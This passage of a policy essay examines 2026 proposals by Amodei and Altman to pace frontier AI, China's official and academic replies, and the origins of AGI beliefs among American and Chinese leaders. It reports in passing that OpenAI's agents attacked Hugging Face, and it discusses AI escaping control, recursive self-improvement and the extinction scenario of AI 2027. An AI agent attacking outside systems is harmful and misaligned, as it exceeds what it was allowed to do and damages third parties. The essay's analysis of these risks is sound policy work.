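Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Alberto also counts Hassabis among the supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

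Musk may not have endorsed pacing at all. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would delay releases rather than research. Altman took the idea further, and in October he presented OpenAI's staff with three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

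Trump's refusal was a bigger obstacle, because the second and third steps need the American government's help. Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace of development. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, and it claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown would benefit a company in that position by making it harder for rivals to overtake it. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but Anthropic's interest in a slowdown is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast AI companies may proceed.

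### The essays of 30 November

Amodei moved some way towards that view in his next essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation on frontier AI should include five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and said that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 for protection from state laws, so Amodei was rejecting something that a company seeking convenient regulation would want.

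Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Such a pause would remove his first objection but leave the other two, so his answer would help show how much of his opposition depends on China.

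Altman published an essay with Greg Brockman on the same day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In an accompanying post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full, he called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". He thought AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, and the essay applied this concern even to perfectly aligned systems. Unlike Amodei, who wanted to limit how fast AI improves, Altman wanted to limit how far it gets ahead of people, and his limit could rise as safety measures improved or human abilities grew.

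OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

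The weakness of this measure is that companies now do much of their work after pretraining. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, which are the models before that later work. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5% to 55%. A lab could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its base model's perplexity, and the other tests would have to detect the improvement.

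The day after the essay appeared, Altman told an Amazon cloud conference in Las Vegas that AI's acceleration would continue through 2027. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he expected OpenAI's next class of models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Expecting acceleration is consistent with wanting limits on it, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) says he also wrote in the essay that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. But his emphasis changed overnight, while government policy and OpenAI's market position did not. The audience explanation predicts this change, since he was now speaking to potential customers.

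### What the companies gave up

Both companies did slow some of their work. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

These actions are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because a leader who only wanted publicity would prefer promises that required no sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay probably benefits OpenAI, its closest rival, the most, which makes the sacrifice more convincing. But Anthropic had other reasons to wait. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which are among the company's most valuable property. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked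 another company, when careful management might have required a halt anyway.

The sacrifices were also limited. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only about 4% to the development time of a model that takes a year. If AI cut development to six weeks, the wait would add a third, and no round of self-improvement could take less than two weeks. The promise therefore slows Anthropic little now, but would slow it much more just when Amodei thinks the promise would matter most. Anthropic might not keep it when that happens, since it had already dropped one promise to pause, in February.

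The labs have not given evaluators full access either. Anthropic has begun working with them and OpenAI has announced some form of access, but Mowshowitz says neither company lets them see everything an employee would, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### How large a lead is enough

Thompson often hears people in the AI industry argue that America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Amodei's rule offers a way out of this deadlock, because a country with a lead can slow down for a while on its own.

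Qian, now at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that anyone in Washington will ever think America's lead is large enough. On a recent visit, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She points out that one way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward faster, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing should restrain.

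Qian thinks the difficulty is mainly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. Some point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that power is little use for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. Others worry that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If people treat strength in any related field as evidence that China is catching up, no result on the index can settle the question.

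Her account of Washington relies on conversations rather than a survey of officials. Amodei is also a partial exception. He wants the largest possible lead, but according to Mowshowitz, he argued in November that America was already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic delayed its model without waiting for the lead to grow.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and adds two months because American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while. It also cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap created by computing power. American labs have about 16 times as much of it, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead.

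If Chinese progress depends so much on American models, slowing the Americans should slow the Chinese too. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs carried on as before, a nine-month lead would shrink by half a month every month and last for 18 months. The Americans would make nine months' progress in that time, which would give them nine extra months for safety work, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. But if having fewer new American models to learn from slowed Chinese labs by a quarter, the same lead would last 36 months and give the Americans 18 extra months.

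The one-quarter figure is invented, and the true figure may be much smaller. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If this reduction lasts, Chinese labs will depend less on American models, and slowing American development will do less to slow China. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold, partly because a grey market in China resells access to Claude.

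A release delay, by contrast, might barely change the gap between American and Chinese labs. If American labs held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to learn from models that were six months older. ChinaTalk thinks the gap could even widen. A delay would give American labs time to test a finished model, but it wouldn't slow the self-improvement that worries Amodei, because the labs would go on building more capable models in private.

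A lead can therefore provide time, probably more than Amodei's rule implies. Qian objects that politicians may refuse to use that time, and Trump's response supports her view.

### Replies from Beijing

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a question from Reuters on 16 September about American calls to slow down. According to a Russian translation by the technology site iXBT, he said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition only got in the way of sensible global governance of AI. In the remarks iXBT quotes, Guo criticises the tone of the American debate and does not discuss how fast AI should develop, though the site presents them as a rejection of slowing down.

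The state newspaper *Global Times* was more specific, describing the plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. This is partly fair, since Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China and preserve America's lead. But it leaves out that he asked American companies to slow down first.

Some Western critics also think Amodei's terms make China likely to refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. In a letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says he thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

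Chinese officials also worry about controlling AI. In June, three months before Amodei's essay, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the world could not ignore the growing risk of "losing control of technology", and warned of serious consequences if governance did not keep pace (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). Amodei also described technology advancing faster than the means of controlling it, but he wanted AI companies to slow down, while Li wanted governments to move faster.

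The views of Chinese AI lab heads on pacing are much less clear. Published accounts of China's reaction quote officials and academics but no lab heads, though founders may have responded in Chinese without being noticed abroad. The closest earlier statements differ. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said in November 2025 that slowing AI was unrealistic because of the profits involved. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which opposed AI self-improvement without explicit human approval. That position is close to Amodei's fourth principle, though Zhang only endorsed a group's wording.

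### The Hong Kong forum

The fullest Chinese reply came from academics at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount" and did not want regulators to hold back AI because of any single worry (*South China Morning Post*, cited in Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

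Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. Karpf had made a similar complaint about Amodei in September, but he saw market incentives as part of the danger and wanted regulation to change them. Gong preferred the model of civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That example fits poorly with his support for market forces, because an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, which can take years. Amodei could use the same comparison to defend pacing.

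The speakers did not deny that AI was starting to improve itself. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, said it had already begun to do so, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei counts such systems among those he fears most, so the two men may disagree less in practice than the headlines suggest.

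They disagree about when to act. Gao would restrict particular systems once they looked dangerous and let everything else continue at full speed. This works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in time. According to Kanchwala, Xue warned that even the most advanced labs might not foresee when a model will exceed its limits. If he is right, Gao's restrictions could come too late. That is an argument for slowing down before anyone knows which model is dangerous, though Xue did not draw that conclusion.

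The Chinese speakers may have cared less about speed because they cared less about coming first. iXBT cites Kyle Chan's view that Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if America reaches AGI first, just as it caught up in electric vehicles and smartphones. Yang Qiang had made a similar point at AGI-Next in January, comparing AI to the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies took the lead in consumer apps. People who expect to catch up don't need to race desperately, and they have little reason to accept a slowdown designed to preserve America's lead.

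Gao and Amodei both favour cooperation between the two countries, but Amodei hopes it will eventually allow everyone to slow down safely, while Gao said it would speed AI up. As a more modest start, Gong wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents, and the two governments to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents to report through the notification mechanism they had announced in September. The American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, both potential negotiators, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at the November summit in Shenzhen.

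## Where beliefs about AGI come from

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis came to AGI through a circle of writers and donors who had discussed superintelligence for decades. Most Chinese founders came to it through universities and corporate laboratories, and Liang through finance. If leaders mostly kept the ideas they absorbed early on, their beliefs would explain much of how they talk today. The best evidence for this would be what they said or wrote before they had companies to promote.

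### From I. J. Good to Anthropic

In 1965, Good predicted an intelligence explosion and hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers also combined hope for such a machine with fear of it. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, took up Good's idea, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. His readers, known as rationalists, gathered on the website LessWrong.

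Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources. Altman recommended the book in his 2015 post on machine intelligence, and his fear that a machine could wipe people out without hating them closely follows Bostrom's reasoning.

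Google DeepMind has similar roots. Shane Legg called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and two years later he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Money also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

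Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, names science fiction as another source. He told Thompson that people building AI in the West believe they are creating the future they read about as children, and mentioned Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. Schneider called this "sort of a hot take", but Amodei discusses the same novel at the end of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This shows that Amodei has read Banks, though the novel may not have shaped his beliefs, since people also cite novels that express what they already think.

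People who read the same writing about superintelligence reached different conclusions. Yudkowsky wants the labs to stop, while Altman credits him with helping to start one. The ideas they read explain why these leaders take superintelligence seriously better than they explain what each leader concluded about it. Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, who are also American but came up through the business software industry, have mocked talk of AGI.

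### The same news, read differently

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AGI "has always been the anchor" for how Americans see AI. When a model solves a famous mathematics problem or causes an accident, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close. China's political leaders, he said, look at new evidence without AGI in mind as the conclusion. He didn't think this made the Americans wrong, only that they had long been drawn to that conclusion.

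Suppose an American thinks the chance that AGI is near is 50% and a Chinese official thinks it is 10%. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. The American should move to 67% and the official to 18%, so the same result leaves one fairly convinced and the other still doubtful. After five such results, they should be at 97% and 78%. Ideas absorbed early can keep reasonable people disagreeing for years, unless strong evidence keeps arriving. If such ideas are why the two countries' leaders disagree, their views should be converging.

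Sheehan compared American debate with the Chinese leadership, not with Chinese founders. A Lowy Institute article on the stories China and the West tell about AI has the same limit. It contrasts China's national AI plan, which promises "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", with Western documents that focus on risks and rights. It also draws on conversations with 25 professionals in Australia, China and the United States, mostly about using AI at work.

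### AlphaGo, Tsinghua and a hedge fund

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie in Wuzhen. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Chinese government published its national AI plan two months after Ke's defeat.

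Chinese AI leaders have since drawn different lessons from AlphaGo. Liang has cited Go as a model for how AI could teach itself. Yao Shunyu uses AlphaGo as an example of how researchers used to work, inventing a method that suited one kind of problem. He told a Tencent conference that the field now had "a universal hammer that can strike any nail", according to Sinica Podcast.

Many of the people who built China's AI industry learned to do research at Microsoft Research Asia, which Kai-Fu Lee set up in Beijing in 1998. Zhang Ya-Qin, now one of the academics who warn about AI, later ran it. Wang Jian went from there to Alibaba, where he founded the cloud business that Eddie Wu now wants to use for superintelligence. The laboratory taught people to publish and to build working systems, and it had no equivalent of LessWrong's long arguments about what goals a superintelligence would have.

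Tsinghua trained another generation. Andrew Yao started an elite computing course there in 2005, and Yao Shunyu (no relation) took it. Tang Jie got his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006 and stayed. He told the AGI-Next summit that in 2019 his group had been doing well internationally in knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of connections. It suspended that work, moved everyone to large models and formed Zhipu to find out whether machines could think "even just a little bit, like humans" (ChinaTalk's translation). Tang took this professional risk three years before ChatGPT, which suggests that he wasn't just following a fashion.

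Liang came to believe in AGI by a stranger route. He made his money by using computers to find patterns in share prices, and his fund had bought thousands of AI chips before DeepSeek existed. In his 2023 interview with Waves, he said that human thought might essentially be language, and that what feels like thinking might be the brain weaving words together. If so, a model trained on enough language might become a general intelligence. This reasoning doesn't rely on Bostrom's argument about goals, which may be one reason Liang talks about how to build AGI and hardly ever about what goals it might have.

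Chinese science fiction has a much weaker connection to these founders. The clearest link is *AI 2041* (2021), which Kai-Fu Lee wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan. Many of its stories are about applications such as insurance, teaching and self-driving cars. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after a Pink Floyd album.

### The "faith gap"

Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* (2025) is an interview with an engineer she calls H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. Wang, who was using AGI to mean superintelligence, suggested that few people in China believed in it. She thought founders used the term because it brought prestige and government subsidies. H agreed completely. He said China's intellectual climate did not encourage "technological faith", and that he could think of perhaps one person in the industry, Liang, who was truly committed to AGI.

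H believed Liang because the conviction affected DeepSeek's engineering. The human brain uses very little energy because only some of it is active at once, and H says Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse" in the same way. DeepSeek accordingly uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. This is better evidence of Liang's belief than a slogan would be, even though the design also saves money and a company with few chips might have chosen it without any theory of AGI.

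H is only one anonymous engineer, and Wang told him her theory before asking whether he agreed. She also edited the conversation heavily and asks readers to treat it as an article. His count of one believer now looks too low. Eddie Wu has called superintelligence Alibaba's ultimate goal, and Tang said at AGI-Next that computers' storage, programming and search abilities might together produce superintelligence. Some of these leaders may want the prestige Wang described, but Tang changed direction in 2019, too early for prestige to explain it well.

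Part of the gap may come from who explains their beliefs publicly, since a founder who has strong beliefs about AGI but doesn't explain them could easily look like one with none. H said Chinese AI suffered from "metaphysical poverty" because everyone was busy building and few stopped to ask what the technology fundamentally was, while Silicon Valley had "too many philosopher kings". Wang observed that Chinese entrepreneurs mostly stay silent or use ghostwriters. H added that they were blunt in private and scripted in public, with little in between.

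There are also fewer places in China where a founder has to defend such beliefs. H said that industry leaders there live in "insulated comfort bubbles", whereas on X anyone can contradict them. Logogram has the impression that Chinese scientists' views on AI risk have not been through the kind of debate common on LessWrong. H debates on LessWrong himself, and he reveres *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an American book about minds and machines. He deleted his account on Zhihu, China's main question-and-answer site, after ChatGPT appeared, because he found the discussion there second-hand.

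### AI 2027 in Chinese

The Chinese response to *AI 2027* shows how such ideas reach people who don't read LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published this scenario in April 2025. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, to build superintelligence. China steals an American model, and in one of the two endings AI exterminates humanity.

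Within a day, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) published a long Chinese article about it, which the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper also carried. The headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters in video games. The article's timeline included self-improving AI and the last months of human control but left out everything about China. A blogger on Tencent News also left out the rivalry, apart from a joke that China had surely woken up to AI ahead of schedule.

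A user of the video site Bilibili cut more, posting only 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt covered the intelligence explosion but stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misaligned AI.

Fuller versions had few readers. A post on the programmers' site Juejin included the model theft, Taiwan and the bioweapon that wipes out humanity, and called the scenario science fiction. Two weeks later it had 24 views, but a discussion of the scenario on Zhihu drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters there objected to China's role as the villain, and some suspected that the scenario was meant to influence American policy. Others questioned its assumptions about alignment, and one took it seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had been good.

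Nobody has established who made the cuts or why, but the original website remained accessible in China, so caution by writers and editors is a more likely explanation than a ban. The cuts generally removed the discussion of geopolitics but kept the discussion of superintelligence. Chinese readers could therefore encounter the idea that AI might end human control without encountering the American argument that one country must build superintelligence first.

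In September 2026, two days after Axios covered the fears of three Anthropic researchers, the Chinese state media site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* article reporting a warning that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* includes a translation. A Chinese founder who never mentions extinction has probably heard the argument, so any difference in belief would come from how he judged it.

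### Whether tradition predicts what executives say

Some writers trace the difference to much older cultural ideas. The head of AI safety at Concordia AI in Beijing has said that Chinese culture emphasises the unity of heaven and humanity. On this view, everything comes from nature, including AI, so technology is more a companion than a destroyer. Minval Politika's Russian summary of a *New York Times* report includes this remark and the claim that stories like *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its maker, seem foreign to Chinese researchers. When *The Straits Times* reprinted Kuo's report, an AI-generated summary at the top presented one expert's interpretation as fact: "Chinese culture sees AI as a part of nature".

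The evidence for the claim comes mostly from ancient texts. An essay in the magazine Noema traces the idea to the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, which treats heaven, earth and humanity as the basic parts of one universe. The essay argues that this is why Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't put people at the centre. Showing that a hedge fund manager in Hangzhou reasons from these texts would require more evidence.

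In *Move Like Heaven, Hold Like Earth*, Zhu asserts that the people who lead China's frontier technologies take this outlook for granted. Powell makes a claim that is easier to test in *Daoist Roots for a Grounded AI*, which is that American AI is meant to match or surpass human intelligence, while Chinese AI tends to be "less presumptuous".

Tang's speech at AGI-Next contradicts Powell's description almost point by point. He took the human brain as his model, supported research into machine self-awareness and thought AI might one day be conscious. Liang expects AI to develop its own successors, and Eddie Wu wants it to surpass people. The description fits Robin Li and Pony Ma better, but it fits Nadella, whose views didn't come from Daoism, just as well.

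The tradition is also broad enough to support opposite conclusions. *Noema*'s essay says Confucianism does not put people at the centre. At a forum near Confucius's birthplace in September 2026, Dimitra Amarantidou, a scholar of Confucianism at Shandong University, said that Confucius teaches us to "keep the humans at the center" when we think about AI. She also said that he could not tell anyone how to regulate rogue AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The Confucian ideal was to pass on old knowledge rather than create something new, but the Mohists, an ancient school close to craftsmen, rejected it, according to an extract from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* published on Big Think.

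Living Chinese thinkers disagree as well. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, argues that China never made intelligence the essence of being human, so intelligent machines threaten less of what Chinese people value about themselves. But he quotes the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who says that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Andrew Yao has warned that AI could eliminate people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of technology as a natural companion.

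People who grew up without *Frankenstein* may still be slower to imagine a machine rebellion, and Chan agrees that existential fear is not part of Chinese tech culture. But his main explanation is the shortage of computing power, which can change within a few years. Confidence in Chinese AI changed within a few months, which a 3,000-year-old tradition can't explain. H told Wang that leading professors had felt "despairing" about China's software until DeepSeek's breakthrough.

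### Leaders who trained in both countries

If beliefs about AGI came mainly from exposure to American ideas, Chinese leaders who trained in the United States should talk about AGI differently from those who didn't.

| Leader | Training | What he says about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University | It is DeepSeek's destination, and AI will develop its own successors |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua doctorate | Machines may exceed people and perhaps become conscious |
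| Lin Junyang | Peking University | It means solving rare problems that nobody else can help with |
| Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh | Giving it up would limit human civilisation |
| Yao Shunyu | Tsinghua, a Princeton doctorate, then OpenAI | AI has already begun to improve itself, gradually |

Foreign training does not predict which executives believe in AGI and which doubt it. Liang and Tang studied only in China, and both expect AI to surpass humans. Lin, who formed his view at Alibaba, told AGI-Next that the technology was advancing in a straight line and only felt exponential. Yao, who formed his after working at OpenAI, similarly expected self-learning AI to bring "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap".

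Yang finished his doctorate in 2019 and founded Moonshot four years later. At AGI-Next he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, to explain why people should keep developing AGI, and said that fear must not stop progress (ChinaTalk). He evidently knows the argument for stopping and rejects it, but he could have encountered it in Pittsburgh, in Beijing or online. We can also learn little from his case about how employers influence beliefs, because he founded the company he speaks for.

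Yao is a better test because he changed employers. He joined Tencent in September 2025, according to OhmyNews' *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선* (2026), or that December, according to Sinica Podcast. Some of his ideas are older than the job. He told AGI-Next that when he presented his work in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, his first slide named autonomous learning as the most important part of ASI. His argument that finding good problems now matters more than inventing methods comes from a blog post he published in April 2025, while still at OpenAI.

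That argument suited Tencent, which has many products and therefore many problems to solve. The order of events suggests that Yao chose an employer that matched his beliefs, although Tencent may also have hired him because of them. Someone who heard him only in 2026 might conclude instead that he was repeating the company's strategy.

Other remarks fit the new job more closely. At Tencent's conference in June 2026, Yao praised the company's honesty and said that a fairly small model able to rival larger ones might be more valuable in China today, according to the Chinese business site Caijing. He also called AI a "long-term game" and compared the present with the first personal computers of the 1970s, Wallstreetcn reported. The comparison was convenient for Tencent, which people accused of being slow. But he also described to the same audience his goal of a long-term AGI organisation in China,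 which Tencent would hardly need if it wanted only better features for WeChat.

Yao attributes the difference between the countries' labs to timing rather than to ancient culture or national politics. He told AGI-Next that OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so Chinese researchers had had less time to build a shared understanding. He also thought that American labs might differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. If he is right, beliefs should spread as people gain experience and change jobs. Wu Yonghui has left Google DeepMind for ByteDance and Hao Zhou has left it for Alibaba, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*, while Tencent has hired researchers from OpenAI and xAI.

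Yao's move is weaker evidence about where beliefs on extinction come from. At Tencent he has warned about hacking and biology but has not predicted human extinction. He does not appear to have predicted it publicly at OpenAI either, so his silence can't be attributed to the move. Better evidence would come from a researcher who had warned about superintelligence at an American lab, then took a senior job in China and either repeated the warning or stopped.

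## How politics, audiences and market position shape what is said

Yao Shunyu's remarks at Tencent are consistent with what he believed before he joined, and they also suit his new employer's needs. It is harder to tell what most executives believe, because nobody recorded their views before they had a company to promote. Governments, audiences and competitors may all influence what they say, and the events of 2026 allow a rough test of each influence.

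### What a Chinese founder risks

The political explanation starts with Chinese officials' power to hurt a founder who says the wrong thing. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai in October 2020. Within two weeks they had halted the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for months.

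Officials can also hurt an AI company by delaying its models. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, as Amodei has estimated, a six-month delay lets rivals match the model at half the cost. The approvals were essentially licences at first and have since become more like registration, though companies still spend many hours on the required tests.

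The state also offers rewards. Liang and Ma both attended Xi Jinping's televised symposium for entrepreneurs in February 2025. Ma's return suggested that officials can restore a founder's standing as well as damage it.

This power doesn't by itself explain silence about extinction. Ma had attacked regulators, not warned that his own technology was dangerous. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on content, such as a chatbot's answers about politics. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said the approach to AI had so far been "live and let live", unlike the crackdowns on Ma, the ride-hailing company Didi and private tutoring. Founders might still be cautious, because they can't know which remarks will annoy an official.

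A blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), gives an unusual indication of what he thought was safe to say. The post, dated 13 September 2026 and translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, is about living alongside superhuman AI. Liu thought society might move towards communism, with AI raising everyone's standard of living, or towards a world like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few technology companies keeping the best AI for a tiny minority. He broke off his description of communism because he was worried about censors, but expressed no such worry when describing the dystopia.

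DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask Liu to take it down, and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. A founder has more to lose than an engineer who blogs, but Liu evidently thought it riskier to write about communism than about superhuman machines.

### What officials now say about losing control

Xi gave his fullest speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he called for attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks" and said AI must always remain under human control. Endogenous risks come from the system itself, such as a flaw in a model's design, while derivative risks come from its effects and uses.

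Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but when discussing future technologies in general. She thought the speech left unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that foreign safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed how much prominence Xi gave the subject. Chinese leaders had usually left safety until the end of their remarks or mentioned it in a list.

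Xi was also speaking to foreigners. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang says he seemed to make a conciliatory gesture to the United States by opening with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, and that he aimed his passages on inclusiveness at developing countries. A Chinese executive could therefore have taken the speech as diplomacy and seen no reason to change how he talked in China.

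The Communist Party's publications then discussed the danger in more detail. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi* carried a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, then explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the whole planet. The commentary also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong concluded that countries should speed up governance rather than refuse to develop AI.

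On 16 November *Qiushi* itself published the article warning that AI might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Its key term, 智能爆发, can mean a runaway "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers understood it more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

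The reference to human survival wasn't entirely new. NDTV's *Explained* reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already used similar language about a principle the regulator adopted in September 2025. In an interview with the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had even said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick results and lead humanity into irreversible danger.

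These publications should have freed executives to speak if they were silent only because the subject was forbidden. But much of this writing places the danger abroad. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the Hugging Face attack. Zeng's interviewer said that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A founder would find it hard to place the danger abroad, because his own company was trying to build the superintelligence he would be warning about.

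Security officials may also worry more about threats to political and social order than about extinction. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen described AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents killing everyone. A founder who wanted to please these officials would promise a model that keeps order and might not mention extinction.

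### Whether founders changed their language

| Date in 2026 | Speaker or publisher | Statement or action |
|---|---|---|
| July | Xi Jinping | AI must always remain under human control |
| July | *Qiushi*'s website | Loss of control is increasingly seen as a real risk |
| August | Zhipu | Delays publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety |
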